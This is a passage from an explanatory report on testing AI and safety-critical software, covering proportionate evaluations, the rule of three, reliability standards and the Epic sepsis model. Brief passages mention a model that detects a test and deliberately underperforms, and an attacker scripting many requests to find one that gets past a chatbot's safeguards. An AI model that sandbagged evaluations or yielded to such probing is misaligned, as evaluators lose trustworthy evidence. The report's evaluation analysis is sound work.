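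Srivastava also separates expected loss from stressed loss, the loss in a severe but plausible scenario. A faulty update that misplaces every patient in ten hospitals for one night might happen once in 20 years, and would barely affect expected loss. The hospitals would still need a way to get through that night, such as going back to paper, and they can check whether they have one without estimating the scenario's probability.

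Many harms have no obvious price. The €20,000 in the triage example has to stand for pain, disability and sometimes death. In their joint paper, Srivastava and Sah let severity stand for almost anything, including violations of civil liberties. In later work, Srivastava rejects converting such harms into money and adding them to financial losses. Where no sensible number exists, evaluators estimate the chance that a harm reaches a stated level, such as "severe", and compare it with a limit for that kind of harm alone.

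There is a good argument for putting an explicit price on harms to health. A hospital that accepts one dangerous error in 100,000 patients, and won't pay to reduce that to one in 200,000, has already put a price on those patients' health. Writing the price down lets patients and doctors object to it.

But when harm is given a price, a low average loss can hide much larger losses for some people. Suppose 1% of the emergency patients don't speak the local language, and the software makes errors on 1% of them and on 0.01% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 0.0199%, just inside the limit of 0.02%, yet each patient who doesn't speak the language faces an expected loss of €100, compared with €1 for everyone else. A separate limit for each group, as in the exam-grading example, would catch this.

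Some rights also rule out a use before anyone weighs its benefits and drawbacks. The EU AI Act bans the use of AI to infer pupils' emotions in schools except for medical or safety reasons, however accurate the system is or however much it saves. Srivastava treats compliance with such a prohibition as a claim that a single observed violation disproves, and holds that no business benefit can offset the violation. Most rights are less absolute. EU law allows a public body to limit someone's privacy, for example, if the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. But the body must justify the effect on that person, and showing that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks overall isn't enough.

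### Which tests are worth their cost

Tests also impose burdens, so a regulator that demands them must be able to justify doing so. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the serious, large-scale risks their models could pose. EU law also requires the regulator's measures to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) explains what proportionality means for a particular evaluation. The article, published in Science, grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, where several of its authors work, though they write in a personal capacity.

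An evaluation must first be suitable, meaning that it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria for this. The evaluation should be realistic, reflecting the conditions in which the harm would occur. It should be sensitive enough to detect a meaningful change in the model, which it can't do if all models get full marks or all get zero. It should also be specific to the risk, and rigorous by the standards of measurement science, which include construct validity.

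The evaluation must then be necessary, meaning that no other evaluation is at least as informative and less of a burden. Burden includes money, computing, staff time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model or interruptions to its service. Suppose the triage hospital could have two doctors score 5,000 stored cases for €50,000, or pay a consultancy €80,000 for a test that is no more informative. The consultancy's test would be unnecessary. If the hospital plotted all the available tests by burden and information and removed the unnecessary ones, the rest would form what economists call a Pareto frontier, along which the hospital can get more information only by accepting more burden.

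The last condition, balance, is that the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. The regulator has to choose a trade-off between the two based on how risky the model seems, how certain that assessment is, and how large the provider is. It should also consider whether the provider created its own difficulties. A company that announces a release date that leaves one week for testing has a weak case that a two-week test is too burdensome.

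Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. This works when the cheap test can rule out danger. For the triage software, the cheap test can quickly rule out safety instead. If the software's true error rate were 0.02%, it would have only about a 4% chance of making any error on 200 stored cases. One error would therefore be good reason to stop before paying for a larger test, but a clean result would be little evidence of safety.

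The article's own example concerns AI models that could help attackers find flaws in software. It compares three existing evaluations:

| Evaluation | Burden | Information |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Lowest: self-contained and cheap to run | The tasks are simplified, so failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of risk |
| BountyBench | Higher: several systems to set up and more computing | More realistic, with a range of tasks that helps show where a model fails |
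| CyberGym | Apparently the highest | Highly realistic, with many varied cases and therefore stronger statistical support |

Each evaluation offers a level of information that the other two can't provide more cheaply, so all three are on the frontier. A regulator might require the first by default and one of the others if there were signs of higher risk. Mougan and colleagues give no prices and no measure of information, so a regulator can use the frontier to think about the choice but can't yet plot it.

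A model may also fail a simple screening test because the testers set it up badly, or because the model detected the test and performed below its ability. This problem matters more for advanced models. Mougan and colleagues want a failure to be convincing and unambiguous before anyone relies on it, but a simple test may not be able to establish that. Screening a model that everybody expects to pass adds work and hardly any information.

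Three decisions remain matters of judgement: how much information is the minimum, whether two evaluations that are informative in different ways count as equally good, and how much burden a given gain in information justifies. Mougan and colleagues hope that research will leave less to judgement in the first two, but expect the third to remain "a scientifically grounded normative judgment". On the third, they lean towards caution because EU law also contains a precautionary principle, and they give considerable weight to continuing to evaluate until evaluators are adequately confident in their estimate of the risk.

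### Two proposals for the whole chain

CIRCLE and R-BED are both attempts to turn the chain into a routine. They are strong at opposite ends of it.

CIRCLE, the method from Schwartz and colleagues, starts with the concerns of the people a system will affect. In the paper's example, school leaders and teachers worry that staff and pupils will rely too much on a chatbot. Evaluators first define this concern as a construct, over-reliance, and then design ways to observe it, such as recording how often a teacher checks an AI-written quiz against the lesson's required learning outcomes. They then run trials with a varied group of people, analyse the results, explain them to the school in plain language, and keep monitoring. Each stage produces a document that the next one uses, so anyone can trace a result back to the concern behind it.

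That should make it harder to end up with a measure like cost. CIRCLE offers much less help with thresholds, and the school would still have to decide how many unchecked quizzes are too many. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower and more expensive than automated benchmarks, and that many teams could not sustain it alone. They use the classroom as an illustration and report no trial of the method in a real classroom.

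R-BED focuses on what happens after someone states a claim. Srivastava's example is a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. One claim is that a check on the company's server blocks refunds above a limit, whatever the AI model does. Before testing, the company decides to count the claim as supported only if the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is at most 10%. Testers force 25 attempts and none succeeds, but the interval reaches 13.7%, so the claim stays "unresolved". The company then adds an independent control, and a separate team forces 60 attempts. None succeeds, and the upper end falls to 6.0%, so the claim is supported.

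The agent still doesn't get a full release, because another claim, that no unauthorised refund is ever completed, has no evidence from realistic operation. R-BED does not allow an unresolved prohibition to count as safe, so the company may run only a 30-day pilot on 5% of its support tickets. Each piece of evidence has a review date and a list of the components it depends on. A major update to the model would invalidate the evidence about over-limit refunds, but a small change to the prompt would not.

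Every figure in that example is invented. Srivastava has published software that checks some of the rules and a script that reproduces the arithmetic, but neither is evidence that the method leads to better decisions. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses to test, including whether reviewers agree on the status of a claim and whether teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost. No one has run any of the proposed studies.

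Srivastava also concedes that a record can follow every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests behind it were poor. The maker of the health algorithm could have recorded the claim that its scores predict cost equally well for Black and White patients, tested it properly and marked it as supported. An organisation could guard against this by using CIRCLE to choose its claims and R-BED to judge the evidence for them. It would have to pay for both, and only reasoned argument suggests that the combination works. That may be worth trying for triage software, but for mail sorting it would cost far more than the errors do.

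## How many tests it takes to show that failures are rare

The triage hospital set a limit of one error in 5,000 patients, or 0.02%. Suppose the supplier runs its software on 5,000 stored cases and finds no errors. The hospital would still need a test with more cases, because software exactly at the limit would produce no errors 37% of the time, and software with twice that error rate would do so 14% of the time.

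### The rule of three

If software errs on a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers usually look for the number of cases at which a clean run would be only a 5% fluke:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. It also means that after *n* cases without an error, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for any *n* above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can't rule out a risk of 3%.

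The triage software therefore needs 3 ÷ 0.0002, or 15,000 clean cases. At €10 a case, the price of the doctors' scoring in the earlier example, that costs €150,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the total rises to 23,000 cases. Showing that dangerous errors stay below their separate limit of one in 100,000 patients takes 300,000 clean cases and costs €3 million. The mail room needs far fewer tests. If it checks 300 letters and finds six in the wrong category, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4%, which is low enough when a missed error costs €5.

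If the hospital allows one error, it needs about 4.7/*p* cases, or 23,700, so that software at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing. Allowing two errors raises the number to about 6.3/*p*, or 31,500. The hospital should decide how many errors to allow before it starts. If it plans for 15,000 cases, sees one error and then extends the test to 23,700, software at the limit has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

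Requiring zero errors in 15,000 test cases also rejects a lot of good software. A product with half the permitted error rate would fail 78% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would still fail about one time in four. A supplier that expects its product to be only slightly better than the limit should plan a larger test that allows some errors.

Showing that failures are rare in each of several groups takes a full set of tests for each group. To show that the 0.02% limit holds for each of five language groups, the hospital needs 15,000 clean cases from each, or 75,000 in all. Collecting them at random could take far longer, because a group that makes up 1% of patients would contribute only about 150 cases to a sample of 15,000, and 150 clean cases show only that the group's error rate is below 2%. The hospital would have to seek out that group's records, and there may be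 too few.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several limits, and that the rule distorts comparisons. Suppose a new treatment has caused no deaths in 100 patients and an old one has caused 10 in 1,000. A doctor who compares the new treatment's upper limit (3%) with the old one's observed rate (1%) will prefer the old one, although the data contain no sign that it is safer. The upper limit is suitable for deciding whether a product has met a target, but it is a poor estimate of the actual failure rate.

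### Older scales that tie rigour to consequence

Engineers linked the required failure rate to the possible harm long before anyone regulated AI. IEC 61508 is an international standard for automatic protection systems, such as one that shuts down an overheating chemical reactor. Engineers estimate the risk without the protection and compare it with the tolerable risk. Suppose an unprotected reactor would cause a fatal accident every 10 years, and its owner will tolerate one every 20,000 years. The protection may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it in the third of the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs).

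*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies the rule of three to these levels. The table gives the failure-free experience needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a system is below each band's upper limit.

| SIL | Chance of failure each time it is needed (for functions needed at most once a year) | Clean demands | Dangerous failures per hour (for functions in frequent or constant use) | Clean hours |
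|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

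Whether an error rate meets a given SIL depends on whether it is measured per demand or per hour. One dangerous triage error in 100,000 patients would meet SIL 4 if each patient counted as a demand. But the software runs all day, so its errors should be measured per hour. In a department with ten arrivals an hour, it would make such an error every 10,000 hours, which is ten times too often even for SIL 1.

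For software, the standard mostly recommends development methods rather than these clean runs. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that it does not require anyone to demonstrate the software's own reliability, and they know of very few cases in which a developer has done so. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, although another part of it states that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate that way.

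Civil aviation sets a stricter target of no more than one catastrophic failure of each kind in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains this figure by starting with a limit of one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together, then dividing it equally among about 100 different failures that could each cause an accident. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

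The US Federal Aviation Administration doesn't rely on that number alone. Designers must assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and ensure that the failure is not catastrophic. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the agency's current guidance, says that numerical values are meant to supplement engineering judgement, not replace it.

### Why very low failure rates can't be shown by testing

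Two papers from 1993 argue that nobody can demonstrate such low failure rates for software before it enters service. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control program that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once every 10 billion hours on average. One copy would have to run for an average of 1.1 million years to fail once, and 10,000 copies running together would need 114 years.

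Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examine shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six bug fixes. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs.

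Running tests faster than real time helps when a system sits idle between inputs. A program that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it could in theory be tested to the aviation standard in 16 months. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second and has no idle time to skip. Someone also has to work out the right answer for every test input, which often takes longer than running the program.

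Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a different argument. Someone who knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing should expect an even chance that it will run for the same time again. So to expect an even chance of another billion hours without failure, one must already have seen the program run for a billion. Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause failures most often appear first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

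A good record with earlier products is weaker evidence that the next one will be reliable than people expect. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next system an 11 in 12 chance of success. The remaining 1 in 12 chance that it misses its reliability target is far too high for an aircraft.

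They accept that very reliable software exists, but argue that people can learn how reliable it is only from long use. Until a large outage in January 1990, for example, American telephone switches had reportedly long met a target of three minutes of downtime a year. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He worries that engineers who merely follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk where a figure is available. The two positions are compatible because 30,000 demands without a failure is a realistic test for some shutdown systems, while 300 million hours without a failure is unrealistic for any system.

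### The 275 million miles

The best-known version of the argument concerns driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their rate is no higher. The rule of three gives 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

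That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths and the company only has to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. Showing that they are safer takes more driving, because a small improvement is hard to distinguish from luck. If the cars are really 20% safer, the company would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing at 95% confidence that they are safer at all. If they are only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles.

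The distances are much shorter for more common harms. Police and insurers record about 77 injuries and 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough, or 1.6 million without a crash. But no real fleet would drive that far without any crash. Showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes.

Companies now run much larger fleets than Kalra and Paddock assumed. With 3,000 cars at the same pace, 275 million miles would take five months. This makes the test more feasible, but the cars drive those miles among the public, so the evidence comes from deployment, too late to justify the first release. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) regrets that the RAND work cites neither of the 1993 papers. He also quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman, who calls the RAND work dated because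 others have since explored the limits of such calculations.

### Ways round the arithmetic

#### Counting what people already know

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the test, and update it with the results. Suppose engineers are 90% sure, from simulations and design reviews, that a driverless car causes deaths at a hundredth of the rate of human drivers. A cautious analyst assigns the other 10% to a rate just above the human one. The odds that the car is that safe start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes about 69 million miles without a death. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies this kind of conservative method to driverless cars, likewise compares 69 million miles with 275 million.

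The saving comes entirely from the prior. Engineers who began 50% sure would need 273 million miles, while those who began 95% sure would need none. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method can make the amount of testing feasible if confidence is already fairly high. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that such confidence needs a scientific basis. In their example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours can claim a million hours only if they more or less believed it beforehand. The conservative method can also require more driving than the alternatives, needing 10 to 20 times as many miles if 43 people die during the driving.

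Using priors openly is still defensible. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that supposedly neutral priors can result in conflicting advice when no failure has occurred, and that deliberately cautious estimates can lead to worse decisions later. It recommends being "candid" rather than conservative. A regulator could accept this and still require a company to publish its prior, so that outsiders can see how much of the company's claim rests on driving rather than on the prior.

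#### Simulation

Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that should supplement road tests. It can save time by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in heavy rain at night once every 10,000 miles, and a car fails to stop in one such encounter in 10,000. The car would then hit someone once every 100 million miles. Showing that the rate is no higher than this would take 300 million miles on the road without such a collision, but only 30,000 simulated encounters without a failure.

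The calculation assumes that the developers know how often such encounters happen, that simulated rain affects the sensors as real rain does, and that their list of dangerous situations is complete. They can check the first assumption against road data and, with more effort, the second. The third is the hardest to defend, because a situation that nobody thought to list will also be missing from the simulator.

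#### Frequent warning signs

Testers can also count events that are more common than the harm. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses disengagements, in which a test car stops driving itself and a person takes over. It combines two years of reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, mainly from Waymo, with a Bayesian prior to plan how much more testing is needed.

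This assumes a stable link between the warning sign and the harm. If driverless cars crashed half as often as human drivers, but at higher speeds that caused twice as many deaths per crash, their crash record would look excellent while the death rate stayed the same. Disengagements have a further weakness, since a company can reduce them by telling its test drivers to intervene less.

#### Backups that fail separately

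Testing a system and its backup separately can understate how often both fail together, because their failures may not be independent. If each fails once in 1,000 times and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. Testers could then support the one-in-a-million figure by checking each system with only 3,000 cases. But Butler and Finelli recount an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them all on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

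Even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose two triage models each err on 1% of patients, and all the errors fall among the 5% of patients with confusing symptoms, where each model errs one time in five. If their errors are independent within that group, both models will be wrong on 0.2% of all patients, which is 20 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent across all patients. Models trained on similar data could well do worse. Testers would also need many tests to confirm that two systems fail independently, because joint failures are the rare events they were trying to avoid waiting for.

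A different kind of backup is more promising. A fixed rule that sends any patient with dangerously low blood oxygen to the front of the queue doesn't depend on the model's training data, and staff can test it in an afternoon. But it covers only the dangers written into it, and it fails along with the model if both use the same faulty sensor. A technical report from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024) includes the use of conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. Work on a fuller specification continues, and voting on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's volume of examples closed in April 2026.

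#### Limiting exposure

The last approach is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection must get it from separate safety mechanisms. Testing the software on 30,000 demands without a failure is then enough to support any failure rate the plant is allowed to claim for it.

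A hospital can do something similar by expanding its use of the software in steps. After 15,000 cases without an error, even software with an error rate at the upper limit would be expected to make only 0.2 errors on the next 1,000 patients. If those cases go well, the hospital can use the software on more patients. This works only if staff notice errors during the early steps and can stop in time. Starting small offers much less protection when a single failure could do great harm.

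### Where the formula breaks down for AI

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that every failure must be detected, with no false alarms, and that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as those in the test. They doubt that even 100 million recorded hours of failure-free operation could support a claim about an operating system's reliability, because they don't see how anyone could show that its future inputs will follow the same distribution. AI systems break these conditions in several ways.

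Reviewers' mistakes already complicate the triage test. If the reviewing doctors spot only half the errors, the hospital needs 30,000 cases in which they find no errors, instead of 15,000. If they also wrongly mark one correct decision in 1,000 as an error, a perfect system would appear to make about 15 errors in the original test, more than the 3 real errors expected from software with an error rate of 0.02%.

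Test cases are often not independent. A supplier might take 500 real patients and have a language model rewrite each nurse's note in 30 ways, which gives 15,000 cases. If the 30 versions of a note always succeed or fail together, the test contains only 500 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6%, 30 times the target. Counting cases from the same night or the same nurse as independent can also overstate the number of trials, though to a lesser degree.

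Samples can also go out of date or omit something. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. The operating records contain no example of that combination, so a new user whose equipment occasionally sends it will see failures that the records gave no reason to expect. In the hospital, the missing input might be a new virus. If 1% of patients have it and the software misplaces a tenth of them, the overall error rate is at least 0.1%, five times the limit, even though the test found no errors. Requiring the mix of patients to match the test exactly would rule out almost any claim about a hospital, because that mix changes every winter. It is more practical to state which patients the limit covers and calculate, as here, how much an untested group could raise the error rate.

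*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, so each update needs new testing. A department with 200 patients a day needs 75 days to collect 15,000 new cases. If the supplier changes the model every month, the department never collects that many on one version. Rerunning old cases is quicker but, as with the X-ray software, it favours a version that happens to do well on those cases. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even an ordinary bug fix can do unlimited damage, and that only a long run without failure shows that it didn't.

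The formula is least reliable when adversaries choose the inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. No amount of ordinary operation would have revealed this dependence. Suppose one randomly worded request in 100,000 gets past a chatbot's safeguards. A test of 15,000 random requests would probably find nothing, but by the same rule of three, an attacker who uses a script to send 300,000 has a 95% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then reuse it and share it with others. For such a system, testers need to search for the worst inputs as an attacker would, and the provider needs a way to block an attack once it is found.

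## What tests on recorded data and benchmarks show

The arithmetic of error-free runs holds only if the test cases resemble those that arise in use. Most tests of AI systems use recorded data, because it is cheap and a wrong answer harms nobody. How much such a test proves depends on where the data came from and which measure of accuracy the testers report.

### Reading the accuracy figures

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat if doctors recognise it early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, offers a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested its second version on 31,951 hospital stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. They counted a score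 of 25 or more as an alert. Their results imply these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 650 | 3,832 | 4,482 |
| No alert | 399 | 27,070 | 27,469 |
| Total | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model flags, was 62% (650 of 1,049). Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag, was 88%. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was only 14.5% (650 of 4,482), so staff would get about six false alerts for every true one.

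The positive predictive value is low mainly because sepsis is rare. If 10% of patients had it instead of 3.3%, about 36% of alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. A hospital therefore can't assume that a supplier's figure will hold for its own patients.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC at the Boston hospitals was 0.86. Readers can't calculate this from the table because it records only whether a score passed 25. The AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold, so a hospital can't tell from a good AUC how many false alerts it will get at the threshold it chooses.

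Calibration is the match between predicted risks and actual rates. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 people a 10% risk, about 100 of them will develop the condition. Halving every prediction would ruin the calibration but not change the AUC, because the ranking would stay the same. The mortgage model discussed earlier could therefore have had an excellent AUC while predicting only half the defaults that occurred. Ranking matters most for software that orders a queue of X-rays, while calibration matters most for setting a bank's reserves. For an alarm, staff need to know the sensitivity and the positive predictive value at the chosen threshold.

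### From a held-out split to silent running

The easiest test to run is a held-out split. Developers set aside a random part of their data, often a fifth, and train the model on the rest. A model that has only memorised its training cases will do badly on the held-out part. But both parts come from the same place and period, so the test can't show that the model depends on, say, one hospital's brand of scanner.

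Testing a system on data from a later period than its training data also measures the effect of changes over time, such as new equipment or a different mix of patients. This requires no outside partner, only old records with dates or time to collect new ones. It covers only the changes that happened between the two periods.

External validation tests a model on data from another site, where the patients, equipment and record-keeping differ. Fewer developers do this, because they need someone else's data. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found external validation in 27 of 75 studies. Only three had prospective evidence, which comes from cases collected after the test began.

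The last step before use is silent running, also called shadow mode or shadow deployment, in which nobody acts on the system's output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that these tests take place in the intended clinical setting. They can reveal practical faults that don't show up in old records, such as a laboratory result that reaches the model an hour too late.

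*The silent trial* shows that a model can perform well on held-out data and still fail on new patients. Developers trained a model to detect obstructed kidneys, mostly in children under two. On a held-out random fifth of the original data, the AUC was 0.90. When they ran the model silently on 523 new kidneys, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed. Obstructed kidneys made up 11% of the original data and 26% of the new data, but a change in that share alone would not lower the AUC, so something else about the patients or their scans must have differed.

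A hospital can use the results of running software in shadow mode to prepare for launch. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a team in Britain's National Health Service ran chest X-ray software this way, then used the findings to configure the software and prepare its safety case. Methods for such trials vary. Researchers who reviewed them found no clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

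How many of these steps a system needs depends on how serious its errors are and how quickly someone would correct them. A held-out split is probably enough for the company mail sorter, because staff will soon notice misdirected letters. For the branch footfall forecast, a test on a later period is also worthwhile, since the bank already has the data. The exam grader needs testing on essays from later years and from schools outside its training data, because a pupil could lose a university place through an error. Emergency triage justifies all four steps, since a patient may be harmed before anyone sees the mistake.

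*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* similarly recommends that software that helps choose heart-rhythm drugs first run with its predictions hidden from clinicians, and that a randomised trial later compare AI-assisted prescribing with ordinary practice.

### The two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019.

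Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model detected 843 of them, or a third. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, 18% of the total, so only 12% of its alerts were correct. Many of the patients with sepsis it detected were already getting treatment, and only 183, or 7% of all sepsis cases, had not received prompt antibiotics. The 183 cases are a more useful estimate of what the model could add to ordinary care than the 843.

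The gap between the two AUCs arose largely because each side defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Its inputs also included antibiotics, so a doctor who prescribed them on suspicion of sepsis could raise the score. The flaw resembles that of the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need, and testing on held-out data with the same labels would not have exposed it.

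Results also differed between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between results reflected real differences between sites rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how the model will perform at any one hospital. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan.

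Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Andrew Wong, who led the 2021 study, also led *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new version was better at every site and on every measure.

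The alert system needs local testing. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. Michigan would miss more cases if it used Emory's threshold. At the right local threshold, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct.

The 60% figure also omits some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

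The alerts were live during this study, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depended on those orders. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. Tuttle's team avoided this problem because the Boston hospitals were running the model without showing its alerts to clinicians.

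That team also evaluated the model in two ways. The usual method counts each hospital stay once and gives the AUC of 0.86. It uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore leaves out earlier false alarms for patients who later develop sepsis. When the team instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were right.

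Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, as hospitals often do to protect staff, reduced the AUC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered. A version tuned to these hospitals' patients would probably do better than the untuned one they used. The hourly figures better reflect the work of a nurse who has to answer each alert. Counting by stay makes more sense if the hospital uses the score only to put patients on a watch list.

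### The evidence behind authorised devices

The Epic model has had unusually many independent tests. The public record contains much less evidence from testing for most AI devices the FDA has authorised.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used an LLM to read the FDA's published summaries for 1,227 AI devices authorised up to July 2025. About 10% of the summaries described prospective testing, a share that hardly changed over the years. The share describing testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. The LLM agreed with human readers at least 82% of the time on these points, which is good enough for trends but not for judging a single device.

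Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public documents for 903 devices. They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices and a statement that none had been done for 218. The documents for the other 180 had no information on whether there had been a study. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 12 were randomised. The documents gave no design for the other 259. Only 29% of the studies had information on results by sex, and 23% by age group.

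In a later census, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked 34 devices to registered trials and found that three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or serious illness. The census probably missed some trials because it relied on registration numbers in FDA summaries. Windecker's team had found 53 prospective or randomised studies among a smaller set of 903 devices, though that is still only 6%.

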